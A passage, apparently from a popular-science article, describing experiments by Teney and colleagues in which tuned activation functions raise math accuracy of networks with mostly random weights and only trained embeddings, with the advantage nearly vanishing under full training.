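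One of their tests connects these results to the lottery ticket account of Life. They left almost the whole network at its random starting weights and trained only the embeddings, which convert between tokens and lists of numbers. On mathematics questions, a network with standard activation functions got 22.3% right and one with tuned activation functions got 39.5%. Tuning evidently makes useful circuits more common among random weights, so the activation function helps determine how many starts are lucky. When all the weights were trained, the advantage shrank to less than one point, with 87.0% for the tuned functions and 86.2% for the standard ones.

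The two studies don't settle whether improving performance on one task has to reduce it on others. Teney and colleagues tuned each set of algorithmic curves on a single narrow task, and they suggest tuning one set on several tasks at once to find out whether the harm can be avoided.
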